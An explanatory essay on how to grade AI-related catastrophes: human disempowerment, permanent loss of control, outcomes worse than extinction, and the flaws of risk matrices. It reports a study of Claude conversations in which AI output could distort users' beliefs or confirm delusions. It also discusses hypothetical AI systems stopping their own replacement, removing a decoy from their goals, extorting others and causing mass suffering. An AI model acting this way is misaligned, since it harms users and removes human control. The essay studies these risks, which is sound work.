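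The index can be negative if the adviser helps the person achieve more than they could alone. But it covers only one relationship and leaves out changes in what the person wants. It also assumes that the person's unaided abilities stay the same, although a driver who has followed directions for a year may no longer know the way without them.

### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

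They consider a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements do not reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest, and an assistant could persuade them that the forest is scrubland, press them to put economic needs first, or draft a public comment that misstates their position.

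A transcript rarely shows someone's real values, so the study mainly measures the potential for disempowerment, rated as none, mild, moderate or severe. For distorted beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic is a mild case, and confirming a user's delusion about a government plot is a severe one. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest. More than 95 percent of the ratings in a test set were within one level of a human's. This is a loose check on a four-level scale, since a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

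| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 1 in 300 |
| Moderate or severe potential, relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| Moderate or severe potential, health and wellness | About 5% |
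| Moderate or severe potential, software development | Under 1% |

The percentages are small, but if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort users' beliefs. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written and immediately regretted it. Most users who had adopted distorted beliefs kept believing them and expressed no regret. Sharma and colleagues therefore regard the rates of actual disempowerment as lower bounds. Someone who is completely misled has no reason to complain, so this method may be most likely to miss the worst cases.

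Among conversations on which users gave feedback from late 2024 to late 2025, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, especially after May 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but the rise could also reflect changes in which users gave feedback or how much they trusted AI. Users gave the conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so approval is a poor indicator of whether people are keeping control.

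The study covers one week and one product, apart from the feedback data, and it counts conversations instead of people. Its definition is deliberately narrow. Sharma and colleagues write that even a prisoner can be empowered within their situation if they understand it and act on their own values. By that standard, humanity could have no say in its future and every conversation could still be rated "none", provided that its AI advisers were honest and respectful.

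The study suggests a link between the two kinds of loss but does not test it. Teams of people and AI assistants might outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' output reflected human values less well. That could gradually move important economic and cultural work away from what people want.

### Forecasting permanence

None of these observations shows whether a loss of control will last. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore separate the present level of human agency from the chance of losing it permanently. They write the first as H, a number from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). The second comes from Q, the probability that people avoid a permanent loss of agency, given that some hazardous process is under way:

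risk of permanent loss = 1 − Q

Suppose an AI system runs nearly everything in one country, so H is 0.2, but the law requires the government to reconsider the arrangement every five years and people still know how to replace the system. Q might be 0.9, which makes the risk of permanent loss 10 percent. In another country, H is 0.7, but officials are dismantling every institution that could challenge the AI system. Q might be 0.3, which makes the risk 70 percent. People in the second country have more control today but are much more likely to lose it permanently. Sienicki and Sienicki do not offer a calibrated scale for H, so these numbers are only illustrative.

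Nobody can confirm that a loss of control is permanent while any humans are alive, because people might still regain control and show that it was temporary. A long period without recovery is weak evidence of permanence. If people had a 1 percent chance each year of regaining control, there would still be a 37 percent chance that they had not done so after a century. Someone who initially considered that case and a permanent loss equally likely should, after a century without recovery, put the probability of permanence at 73 percent. If the yearly chance were 0.1 percent, the same century should raise the probability from 50 percent to only 52 percent.

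Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a claim of permanence needs separate evidence about why control could not be restored. Such evidence might show that people have no other way to run essential services, or that an AI system can stop any attempt to replace it. This evidence supports a forecast that control will not be restored, but it does not establish that the loss is permanent. The layers of irreversibility that Gomez and colleagues use for AI incidents have the same limitation.

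The table grades the sixth outcome on each measure.

| Measure | Grade of permanent disempowerment |
|---|---|
| Labour's share of output | Probably near 0%, but the outcome does not require this |
| Share of output that people direct | Low, though each person may have more to spend |
| Individual power in bits | May rise with incomes |
| Collective power in bits | 0 for decisions about the common future |
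| Oberman's index | Positive, zero or negative, depending on the advice |
| Ratings of conversations | From "none" to "severe" |
| Level of agency, H | 0 |
| Risk of permanent loss, 1 − Q | 100% by definition, but only a forecast in practice |

Only the collective measure and the level of agency reliably register the loss of control. Extinction and permanent disempowerment both have an agency level of 0, so the agency scale alone cannot distinguish them. Sienicki and Sienicki record biological survival and civilisation's capacity alongside agency and do not combine the three into a single score.

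### Degrees of control and a point of no return

Chin and colleagues argue that AI systems far less capable than a superintelligence already cause individuals and groups to lose control to varying degrees. On their account, people can lose control of a minor goal without losing control of a more important one, and AI can disrupt people's control without gaining any itself.

Human control can decline gradually and still pass a point of no return, because the less influence people have, the harder it is to regain. Kulveit and colleagues expect losses to reinforce each other. For instance, companies that profit from replacing workers could use the money to influence laws that might have protected those workers.

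A simple invented model shows how this could work. In it, delegation to AI lowers H by 0.016 a year, and people win back 0.1 × H × (1 − H) a year. They win back little when H is low, because they need some influence to regain more, and little when H is high, because they have less to regain. Gains and losses balance at H = 0.2 and H = 0.8. If H starts at 0.25, people win back about 0.019 in the first year, slightly more than they lose, and H climbs towards 0.8. If it starts at 0.15, they win back only about 0.013, and H falls to 0.

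The two starting points differ by only 0.1, but one leads to recovery and the other to a complete loss of control. In this model the point of no return is at a fifth of full agency, so a grader who waited for H to reach 0 would recognise the catastrophe years too late. Nobody knows the real rates, or whether real societies have such a point. Better laws or a change in technology could move any such point.

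Disempowerment is therefore best described by two continuous quantities. H measures how much influence people have now, and 1 − Q measures how likely they are to lose it for good. A single label such as "humanity has lost control" does not show which one has changed.

### What a well-treated humanity has lost

People could agree on how much control humanity had lost and still disagree about how bad that was. Kulveit and colleagues write that relative disempowerment would be "an enormous loss of human potential" even if nobody's quality of life fell below today's level, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its chosen ends.

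The online essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad. It argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that an AI system aligned with human interests could handle complex problems much better. On this view, people might get more of what they want by handing over control than by keeping it, and refusing could be a grave mistake.

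The share of the future lost can express both views. Suppose a future under human control is worth 100 units. If AI rule gave people nearly everything that matters and the future was worth 95 units, permanent disempowerment would destroy 5 percent of the value. If people lived comfortably but the future was worth only 3 units, the loss would be 97 percent. If AI systems governed better than people, the future might be worth 120 units, and the loss would be −20 percent, meaning a gain. The disagreement is partly a factual one about how well AI would govern, and partly about whether making their own decisions matters to people apart from the results.

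The case for handing over control is strongest when people can take it back. A government that lets AI systems run its hospitals, courts and budgets can still correct mistakes if it can replace those systems after an election. Sienicki and Sienicki do not count such delegation as permanent disempowerment, however extensive it is. In the sixth outcome, people cannot take control back, so its severity depends on how AI systems will treat them for the rest of history. If good treatment had a 0.1 percent chance of ending each year, it would have a 63 percent chance of ending within a thousand years.

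## Outcomes worse than extinction

If AI systems one day stopped treating a disempowered humanity well, people could end up in the seventh test outcome, in which everyone survives but lives permanently in conditions worse than death. A severity scale that stops at extinction gives this outcome either the same grade as extinction or no grade at all.

### Where zero sits

A severity scale can treat extinction as the worst possible outcome, just as zero on the Kelvin scale is the lowest possible temperature. It can also treat extinction as a reference point with worse outcomes below it, like the freezing point of water on the Celsius scale.

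Suppose humanity's expected future is worth 100 units. If a scale defines extinction as the worst possible outcome and sets it at 0, a world of permanent misery cannot score lower. If 0 only means a future that contains nothing good or bad, the miserable world can be worth less than 0, say −50. The loss of expected value is then 100 percent for extinction and 150 percent for the miserable world.

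A scale that sets extinction at zero also needs to define extinction precisely. The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, distinguishes the process of becoming extinct from the condition of being extinct. The condition is the better candidate for zero because nobody is left to suffer. Billions of people may suffer during the process, and a grader can count their pain and deaths as a separate loss.

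Bostrom's 2002 definition of sudden extinction as a catastrophe assumes that being alive is not worse than not existing, which is false in outcome 7. He considered the possibility that humanity might become "illuminated" and choose to stop reproducing. He thought this choice would be no existential disaster if people would be better off never existing, as Silenus tells King Midas in a Greek myth.

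### S-risks and hyperexistential catastrophes

Bostrom's 2013 grid included a category for "hellish" outcomes, but he gave no examples. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) gives some: long torture followed by death for one person, and a "global hellscape" for everyone. The paper defines a suffering risk, or s-risk, as a danger of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering that has existed on Earth so far. The table shows its three types of outcome.

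| Type | Requirement | Outcome 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomical suffering | At some time, part of the population suffers more than everyone in Earth's history | Perhaps, depending on how long it has lasted |
| Net suffering | At some time, mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones | Yes |
| Pan-generational net suffering | Mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones among all the people who will ever live | Yes |

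An s-risk is not always worse than extinction. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, gives the example of a future with 10^25 unhappy beings and 10^35 happy ones. That is an s-risk but not an existential risk, because happy beings outnumber unhappy ones 10 billion to one. Conversely, Outcome 7, a century of misery for 8.2 billion people, is worse than extinction by definition but might not be an s-risk, because it might not exceed all past suffering, especially if that includes the suffering of animals.

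Althaus and Gloor object that Bostrom's definition of existential risk groups extinction with events that cause vast suffering. They define an s-risk as one whose suffering would be significant compared with the suffering people already expect in the future. An event that qualifies when people expect little suffering could therefore fail to qualify when they expect a lot.

A *hyperexistential catastrophe* is an outcome worse than extinction. AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* applies the idea to any outcome of advanced AI worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. The definition in the EA Forum's *Hellish existential catastrophe* also requires negative value on an astronomical scale, so a small world of permanent misery might meet only Yudkowsky's definition.

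The online essay *Varieties of doom* describes AI "doom" as a distribution of outcomes, some milder than death and some worse. It argues that switching between these outcomes in discussion makes people seem to agree about what will happen when they don't.

### How AI could cause them

DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* sorts s-risks by origin. Incidental s-risks are side effects of pursuing large goals, agential s-risks involve intentional harm, and natural s-risks happen without anyone's involvement.

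In Sotala and Gloor's main incidental scenario, a superintelligent system might build large numbers of software agents or robots as workers and make them capable of pain if that was the most efficient way to control them. It might leave out pleasure. Some psychologists think that positive emotions encourage people to explore and build up their own resources, and this behavior might not be useful in obedient workers.

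A system might also simulate human beings in enough detail that the simulations are conscious, experiment on them and then delete them. Bostrom calls this "mind crime". One published estimate is that a single star could support 10^25 minds. If one in a million of those minds lived in misery, there would be 10^19 victims, more than a billion times today's human population.

Suffering could also result from conflict between AI systems. A system without compassion can extort concessions from a compassionate one by threatening to create suffering. Yudkowsky points out that an AI system that fully understood human values and was vulnerable to extortion would be an especially good target, because the most effective threat would be whatever is worst by those values. If an error reversed the sign of such a system's goals, the system would pursue that worst outcome without any threat.

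A lasting tyranny could cause extreme suffering even without conflict. Sotala and Gloor imagine a regime that uses advanced technology to keep criminals and other "undesirables" alive indefinitely in order to torture them. Economic competition could also cause widespread misery, without anyone being cruel. If digital copies of human minds did most of the world's work, and anxious copies worked harder than contented ones, employers who used contented copies might go out of business. Hanson has argued that digital workers would generally be happy, but this depends on happier workers being more productive.

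### How ethical theories rank the same future

Ethical theories agree more about outcome 7 than about futures that contain both happiness and misery. In a simple calculation, Sotala and Gloor count a mostly happy life as +1, a mostly unhappy life as −1, and never existing as 0.

Suppose 100 billion people will be born in the future, of whom 90 billion will live mostly happy lives and 10 billion mostly unhappy ones. Suppose also that the 8.2 billion people alive now have half their lives left on average and will be happy for the rest of them. Their remaining years then count as 4.1 billion happy lives. Extinction today would prevent all of this, so it scores 0.

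| View | Value of survival, in billions | Compared with extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | 90 + 4.1 − 10 = 84.1 | Better |
| Suffering-focused: one unhappy life outweighs 20 happy ones | 90 + 4.1 − 200 = −105.9 | Worse |
| Person-affecting: only people alive now count | 4.1 | Better |
| Person-affecting: future misery counts, future happiness does not | 4.1 − 10 = −5.9 | Worse |
| Rights-based | No sum | Depends on whose rights each outcome violates |

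Total utilitarians add up everyone's wellbeing and give equal weight to happiness and suffering. Sotala and Gloor expect them to accept even astronomical suffering if greater happiness is impossible without it. A superintelligent system that followed this theory might colonise space with robots that suffer if designing better ones took longer, because by one estimate each second of delay loses 10^14 potential lives. Total utilitarians would still reject any future in which unhappy lives outnumber happy ones.

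Suffering-focused views give more weight to preventing misery than to creating happiness. Althaus and Gloor use the term "normative exchange rate" for the amount of happiness that can counterbalance a given amount of suffering. In this example, the ranking of survival and extinction changes at a rate of 9.41. Someone who thinks it takes nine happy lives to counterbalance one unhappy life will prefer survival, while someone who thinks it takes ten will not. Two people with similar values can therefore give opposite answers.

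Some people think that no amount of happiness can outweigh torture. Taken literally, this puts any future with one torture victim, including a continuation of today's world, below extinction. Another view, with roots in Epicurean and Buddhist thought, is that happiness is merely the absence of suffering. On a strict version, a perfectly contented world is worth no more than an empty one, so nothing scores above 0.

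Person-affecting views hold that making existing people better off matters more than creating happy people. The two versions in the table disagree because only one also counts the misery of people not yet born. Sotala and Gloor quote Greaves, who finds it remarkably difficult to build an acceptable theory from the idea that creating people is morally neutral.

Under rights-based theories, killing everyone violates their right to life, and trapping a mind in severe suffering with no way to escape violates its autonomy. These theories can condemn both without adding up harms or ranking the two outcomes.

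Knutsson draws on the ethics of risk. He considers it especially wrong to expose people to extreme suffering without their consent when someone else gets a "pure benefit", meaning one that does not reduce anything bad. Driving slightly too fast can be justified, even though it endangers pedestrians, if it saves an injured person from chronic pain, but not if it makes someone's pleasure more intense. He applies this to attempts to fill space with happy people, because the victims in a terrible future would not be the individuals who would have been happy in a good one.

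Knutsson denies that a lack of future happiness is a disaster, and compares it to a lifeless planet that stays lifeless. He still counts each death in an extinction as a personal disaster. He concludes that people should generally prevent extinction only by means that do not increase the risk of large-scale severe suffering.

All four calculations in the table rank outcome 7 below extinction, because everyone in it, including people alive now, has a life worse than death. The theories differ only on how much worse than extinction it is.

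### Do people consider some kinds of survival worse?

Surveys about extinction rarely ask this question directly. In the preliminary survey of 183 Americans by Schubert and colleagues, 78 percent called human extinction bad when the only other option was "not bad". Asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, they averaged 4.45 on a seven-point scale, close to the midpoint of 4. The public seems undecided on a question that divides total utilitarians from people with person-affecting views.

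In the unprompted version of their main experiment, 83 percent of British participants and 66 percent of Oxford students ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst. The others ranked the outcomes differently, and some may have preferred extinction to a disaster that killed 80 percent of humanity. But none of the five versions of the question offered a miserable future as the alternative to extinction, so the experiment did not test outcome 7.

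Some Cold War polls asked people to choose between nuclear war and Communist rule. During the Berlin crisis, *Time* magazine reported a British Gallup poll that asked, "Would you rather be Red than dead?" Of those polled, 31 percent chose Communist rule, 21 percent chose nuclear war and 48 percent refused to answer. *Better Dead Than Red*, an online exhibit on civil defence, reports a 1961 poll in which 82 percent of Americans preferred nuclear war to communism.

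These polls are weak evidence. Time itself called the British question loaded, and the high refusal rate makes the remaining answers hard to interpret. A person could also choose nuclear war in the hope of surviving or winning it, although only 3 percent of Britons thought they had a good chance of living through one. Communist rule was not certain to last forever, and it was not worse than death for most people who lived under it.

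People may also value humanity's survival for its own sake. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found that people preferred a long future with few people at a time, such as a million people for 300,000 years, to a shorter one. People who value survival in this way may prefer a slightly miserable future to extinction, whereas a scale that sets zero by welfare alone would rank extinction higher.

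### Health states that score below death

Health researchers have more experience with negative scores. Sotala and Gloor cite a 2016 study by Rubin, Buehler and Halpern of hospital patients with severe illnesses. Most of the patients considered each of several conditions worse than death, including being unable to get out of bed, depending on a feeding tube, and losing control of their bladder and bowels. They were not necessarily judging from experience. Some people with terrible illnesses choose voluntary euthanasia where the law allows it, which is stronger evidence that they consider their condition worse than death.

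Health economists often score a year in full health as 1 and being dead as 0. To score a worse state, they can ask how many healthy years would have to follow a period in that state to make the whole sequence exactly as good as dying at once. If a person says that four years in the state would need six healthy years to make up for them, the score v satisfies

4 × v + 6 × 1 = 0

so v is −1.5. If three months in the state would need 9.75 healthy years, v is −39. A few such answers can dominate an average, so researchers have often compressed negative scores to keep them from going below −1. That limit is a convention, like the top level of many severity scales.

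The health example shows that people can compare a state of life with death and give a usable number. The method is harder to apply to a whole civilisation, because the patients were rating their own possible futures, while someone who grades outcome 7 is judging the lives of billions of other people.

People in slums report less satisfaction with their lives than richer people do, but more than one might expect, so a scale based on how outsiders imagine those lives could rate them too low. However, people who are satisfied with their lives can still suffer. Sotala and Gloor also cite research showing that, on average, people never fully recover from events such as widowhood or disability.

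### Objections to grading below extinction

Some people consider these outcomes too speculative to grade. Many of them require AI systems that can suffer, and nobody knows whether that is possible. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, defined a suffering AI system as an advanced system "able to experience pain and suffering", but this definition does not help anyone recognise one.

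Althaus and Gloor reply that the probabilities of many unlikely scenarios add up. If ten independent scenarios each have a 1 percent chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is 9.6 percent. But the scenarios may not be independent. If all ten require digital minds that can suffer, and there is only a 5 percent chance that such minds are possible, the chance that at least one happens cannot exceed 5 percent. Sotala and Gloor mention the argument that people are usually "not evil, just lazy", so something more efficient may replace cruel practices such as factory farming.

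A severity scale can grade an outcome without estimating how likely it is, but the severity of these outcomes is also uncertain. If very simple programs can suffer, there could be vastly more victims than if suffering requires a complex model of oneself. A grade would have to be a wide range, even on a logarithmic scale.

A second difficulty is combining intensity with duration. Suppose a formula gives an hour of headache 1 point and an hour of torture 1 million points. Two million hours of headache would then score as worse than an hour of torture. Many people think no number of headaches could be as bad as torture, so raising the figure for torture to a billion would not satisfy them.

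One way to compare outcomes worse than extinction is to add up only suffering of similar intensity. Torture of a million people is worse than torture of a thousand for the same length of time, and ranking the two doesn't require an exchange rate between different intensities of suffering. This method can't rank some pairs of outcomes, such as a few people in agony and many people in milder distress.

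A more serious worry is that a scale that ranks extinction as less severe than some kinds of survival might encourage someone to cause extinction to prevent a terrible future. Truthdig's *The Bright Side of Extinction* describes a long philosophical tradition of seeking to eliminate future suffering through nonexistence.

Ranking one outcome above another does not give anyone the right to bring about the preferred one. A patient may consider a condition worse than death, but that does not entitle a stranger to kill everyone who might develop it. Killing billions of people who want to live is also wrong on rights-based views, whatever it prevents.

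As with a loss of control, nobody could know that a terrible world was permanent. If such a world had a 40 percent chance of recovering to a future worth 100 units and would otherwise be worth −50, its expected value would be 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 50, or 10 units. That is better than extinction, which is worth 0 and allows no recovery. Sotala and Gloor recommend cooperating with people who work to prevent extinction and looking for measures that reduce one risk without increasing the other. The Center on Long-Term Risk also recommends such cooperation.

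Yudkowsky worries that a single error or act of extortion could lead an AI system to pursue outcomes worse than death if it has a detailed representation of them. He considers giving such a system a decoy, a harmless event that it rates as the worst possible outcome, but expects that a capable system would delete the decoy from its goals. He prefers not to represent such outcomes in an early system at all. People who label training examples could give death and anything worse the same "bad" label. The risk Yudkowsky describes is a good reason to keep a detailed scale out of an AI system's goals, but not a reason for government planners to avoid using one.

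Leaving these outcomes off a planner's scale can make a gamble look safer than it is. Suppose a government must choose between two policies.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good future, worth 100 | 90% | 92% |
| Chance of extinction, worth 0 | 10% | 3% |
| Chance of lasting misery, worth −300 | 0% | 5% |
| Expected value if the scale stops at extinction | 90 | 92 |
| Expected value on a signed scale | 90 | 77 |

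A scale that stops at extinction gives lasting misery a value of 0, so policy B seems slightly better. Policy B loses 15 units when the scale includes negative values. The value of −300 for lasting misery is invented, but policy A is still better as long as that value is below −40. Althaus and Gloor make a similar point when they compare preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets for possible futures, some of which are terrible.

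### Signed scales, separate axes and flags

A signed scale extends below extinction. With today's expected future at 100 and extinction at 0, outcome 7 has a negative score. This is the only design of the three that ranks every outcome in one order, and planners can use it to calculate expected values. Its designers must choose how much happiness offsets a given amount of suffering, and a mixed future can score 84 or −106 depending on that choice. They must also decide whether to limit negative scores. A limit would again group very different outcomes together, but without one, a tiny chance of an enormous negative score could dominate every decision.

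A separate axis for suffering avoids the exchange rate. It could show the base-10 logarithm of the total person-years spent in conditions worse than death. For the next table, suppose that each person who dies spends their last week in such conditions, and that outcome 7 always involves 8.2 billion people. The signed scores again use 95 and 50 percent chances of recovery from the collapse.

| No. | Outcome | Signed scale | Suffering axis | Flag |
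|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payment attack | Near 100 | No suffering counted | No |
| 2 | Grid failure | Near 100 | 2.6 | No |
| 3 | Pandemic | Near 100 | 5.6 | No |
| 4 | Global collapse | 95 or 50 | At least 7.9 | No |
| 5 | Extinction | 0 | 8.2 | No |
| 6 | Permanent disempowerment | Depends on the future that follows | No suffering counted | No |
| 7 | Conditions worse than death | Below 0 | 11.9 after a century, 15.9 after a million years | Yes |

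The suffering axis separates a century of outcome 7 from a million years of it, and it puts both on the same scale as a pandemic. It has the usual weaknesses of a logarithmic scale, such as having no value for an outcome without suffering. It also treats all conditions worse than death as equally intense, so distinguishing them would require a separate figure for each level of intensity. Even a high figure does not show whether an outcome is worse than extinction. The 10^25 unhappy beings in the Center on Long-Term Risk's example would score 25 if each suffered for only a year, yet total utilitarians would welcome the future containing them.

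A flag is a yes-or-no mark beside the main score for outcomes that may be worse than extinction. It is the easiest design to add to an existing scale and needs no estimate of how much worse an outcome is. But people who disagree about how much happiness can make up for suffering would flag different futures when a future contains both, so the flag would need a third setting, "disputed". A world with 8.2 billion victims and a galaxy with 10^19 victims would also get the same mark. Printing the figure from the suffering axis beside the flag would show that difference without requiring agreement on how to weigh happiness against suffering.

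## Combining several measures into one grade

A planner who has to compare a dozen scenarios usually wants one ranking, which means combining grades for deaths, money, rights and control. The simplest rule takes the highest level that an outcome reaches in any category:

grade = max(deaths level, money level, rights level, control level)

Saeri and colleagues gave the experts in their survey this rule. A weighted sum lets every category count:

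grade = w1 × deaths level + w2 × money level + w3 × rights level + w4 × control level

where the weights add up to 1. Converting everything to one unit, usually money, uses amounts instead of levels:

total = money lost + deaths × value of a life + price of lost rights and control

The fourth method reports the scores on all the measures instead of combining them into a single number. It ranks one outcome as more severe than another only if the first is at least as bad on every measure and worse on at least one.

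The table applies these rules to three of the seven test cases, using levels from the five-level AI rating. The payment attack's $20 billion loss counts as level 4, the category for democratic norms represents control, and the attack and the grid failure are assumed to leave rights and democracy intact.

| Method | Payment attack | Grid failure | Permanent disempowerment | Most severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
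| Worst category | 4 | 5 | 5 | Tie |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 1.75 | 2.75 | 3.0 | Disempowerment |
| Weighted sum, 0.4 for deaths and 0.2 for the rest | 1.6 | 3.0 | 2.6 | Grid failure |
| Money, with deaths at $14.2 million | $20 billion | $1.28 trillion | A gain | Grid failure |
| Profile: deaths, money, rights, control | 4 for money, otherwise 1 | 4, 5, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 5, 5 | No overall ranking |

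Raising the weight on deaths from 0.25 to 0.4 reverses the ranking of the grid failure and permanent disempowerment. When severity is measured in money, disempowerment counts as a gain unless lost control is assigned a price. If that price exceeded the income gain by more than about $157 per person, disempowerment would rank as worse than the grid failure.

Weights express what someone cares about, so it matters who sets them. In *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, Wall (2011) examines a US Army table that scores likelihood from 1 to 5 and consequence from 1 to 4, then weights them by 0.4 and 0.6 without explanation. He argues that such scores are meaningless unless they come from the person making the decision. Wall describes the army's method as multiplying the weighted scores, but the figures in the table are sums. A catastrophic event that almost never happens gets 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.8,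 and a likely event with marginal consequences gets 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.4. Multiplying the unweighted scores gives 4 and 6, which reverses the order. Weights don't affect a ranking by products, because they multiply every product by the same 0.24.

Ranking by profile needs no weights or prices, but it leaves many pairs unranked. When the measures are deaths, lost output and people's ability to decide their own future, it puts outcomes 1 to 5 in the expected order but cannot compare permanent disempowerment with any of the first four. It also ranks extinction as worse than outcome 7, in which everyone lives in conditions worse than death, because nobody dies in outcome 7. Adding suffering as a fourth measure removes that error but leaves the two outcomes unranked. The method is reliable only if the list of measures is complete.

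### Cox's critique of risk matrices

A risk matrix combines severity, shown in its columns, with probability, shown in its rows. The colour of each cell, from green to red, shows how much priority a hazard should get. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* lists a "quick appreciation of the most significant issues" as an advantage of these matrices.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, argued that a risk matrix can be worse than useless. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10 percent) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give very different risks the same rating, which he called range compression, and it can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

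A two-by-two risk matrix can rate one hazard above another that has greater expected harm. Suppose that probability and severity both run from 0 to 1 and the matrix divides each at 0.5. A hazard with a severity of 0.7 and a probability of 0.05 has an expected harm of 0.035, and the matrix rates it medium because its severity is high and its probability is low. A hazard with a severity and a probability of 0.375 each has an expected harm of 0.14, four times as much, but the matrix rates it low.

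Both hazards fit the formula probability = 0.75 − severity. Cox used a similar relationship, in which worse hazards are rarer. With these numbers, every hazard rated medium has a smaller expected harm than every hazard rated low, so a planner who relied on the ratings would do worse than one who chose at random. AI disasters may well follow a similar pattern, with many small incidents and few very large ones.

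No choice of colours can prevent every reversal. A hazard twice as severe as another has the same expected harm if it is half as probable, so hazards with equal expected harm lie on a downward-sloping curve. The cells have horizontal and vertical edges, so these curves cut through the cells. The same problem affects a grid of two harms, such as deaths and money, if the aim is to rank outcomes by their total.

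Cox therefore set three more modest requirements, which Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains:

- Every hazard in a red cell has a greater expected harm than every hazard in a green cell.
- A gradual rise in probability and severity cannot take a hazard from green to red without passing through another colour.
- Hazards with equal expected harm get the same colour, as far as the red and green cells are concerned.

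The first requirement means that a red cell can never share an edge with a green one, because a curve of equal expected harm would cross that edge, leaving some points on the green side above the curve and some on the red side below it. Only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix with three colours meets all three requirements. The left column and bottom row are green, the top right cell is red, and the other three cells are yellow. A four-by-four matrix also has only one consistent colouring, with four red cells in the top right corner.

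The oil-industry magazine JPT reported that most papers in one review had inconsistently coloured risk matrices, with some red cells representing less risk than some yellow ones.

Consistent colouring still handles extreme outcomes badly. In the three-by-three matrix with equal steps, the bottom row covers every probability up to one third. A 25 percent chance of human extinction, which has a severity of 1, is therefore green, with an expected harm of 0.25. A hazard with a probability and a severity of 0.4 is yellow, although its expected harm is only 0.16.

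### Testing and defending the matrix

*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) tested Cox's critique of risk matrices on 12 infections that blood transfusions can spread, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. It used logarithmic steps because the frequencies varied about a millionfold. More severe infections tended to be rarer (correlation −0.81), so the data met Cox's condition for misleading results.

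The green cells covered a thousandfold range of expected harm, from about 0.003 to 3, but every infection in a yellow cell had a greater expected harm than any in a green one. A reversal appeared only when Vatanpour and colleagues added four data points generated from a curve they had fitted to the real ones. Two of the added points were yellow, with expected harms of 0.21 and 0.5, while the real TT virus was green with an expected harm of 3.

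Vatanpour and colleagues advised against a "wholesale abandonment" of risk matrices and recommended that matrices inform decisions without driving them. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) lists 24 problems and recommends fully quantitative methods instead.

Talbot (2023), who also promotes risk-assessment software, defends risk matrices more confidently in *Yet another article about risk matrices*. He objects that critics test badly designed matrices, that hardly anyone uses two-by-two ones, and that competent users also draw on historical data, threat assessments and modelling. He points out that Cox himself called for caution. In his experience, combining overlapping risks usually shrinks a list of several hundred to between 30 and 50, and dealing with the ten most serious typically takes care of the next 20.

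This is a reasonable defence of using a matrix for building sites or travel plans, where a full analysis would cost more than most errors, but it is weaker for AI catastrophes. Talbot's answer to range compression is to notice it and re-evaluate the affected risks. If one cell contained both a pandemic and extinction, re-evaluating them would require the figures that the matrix left out.

Readers can also misunderstand a correctly coloured matrix. In two online experiments with 2,699 participants, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021, *How People Understand Risk Matrices*) found that matrices were not always better than plain text. When each step on an axis multiplied the quantity, labels that grew in the same way, such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, helped people more than labels from 1 to 5.

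### Lorenz curves for ordered levels

Two recent papers try to summarise ratings of AI incidents without deciding how far apart the severity levels are. Both adapt the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show inequality. The standard curve plots the share of all income that goes to the poorest 10 percent, 20 percent and so on. It can't be applied directly to severity levels because it requires amounts that can be added together.

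Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, replace cumulative income with the position of each level in the order. Incidents line up from mildest to most severe, and the curve rises by 1/M at each of the M levels. Their index, AIH, is the area under the curve. If 80 of 100 incidents are at level 1 and 20 are at level 5, the curve climbs from 0 to 0.2 over the first 80 percent of incidents and from 0.8 to 1 over the rest:

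AIH = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26

Renumbering level 5 as 50 would not change this result, so in that sense the index uses only the order of the levels. But it still treats the levels as equally spaced, because each one raises the curve by the same amount. The area always equals (average rank − 0.5)/M, and Vei and colleagues show that AIH is a linear function of the Criticality Index, a cyber risk measure that averages ranks.

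The index can therefore mislead in the same way as an average of grades. Suppose one category has 100 incidents at level 3, and another has 60 at level 1 and 40 at level 5. The first has a higher AIH (0.5) than the second (0.42), but on the physical-harm column of the five-level rating, the first could have caused at most 9,900 casualties and the second more than 40 million deaths.

A method that used only the order of the levels would compare the share of incidents at or above each level. It could not rank the two categories in this example, because the first has a larger share of incidents at level 3 or above and the second has a larger share at level 5.

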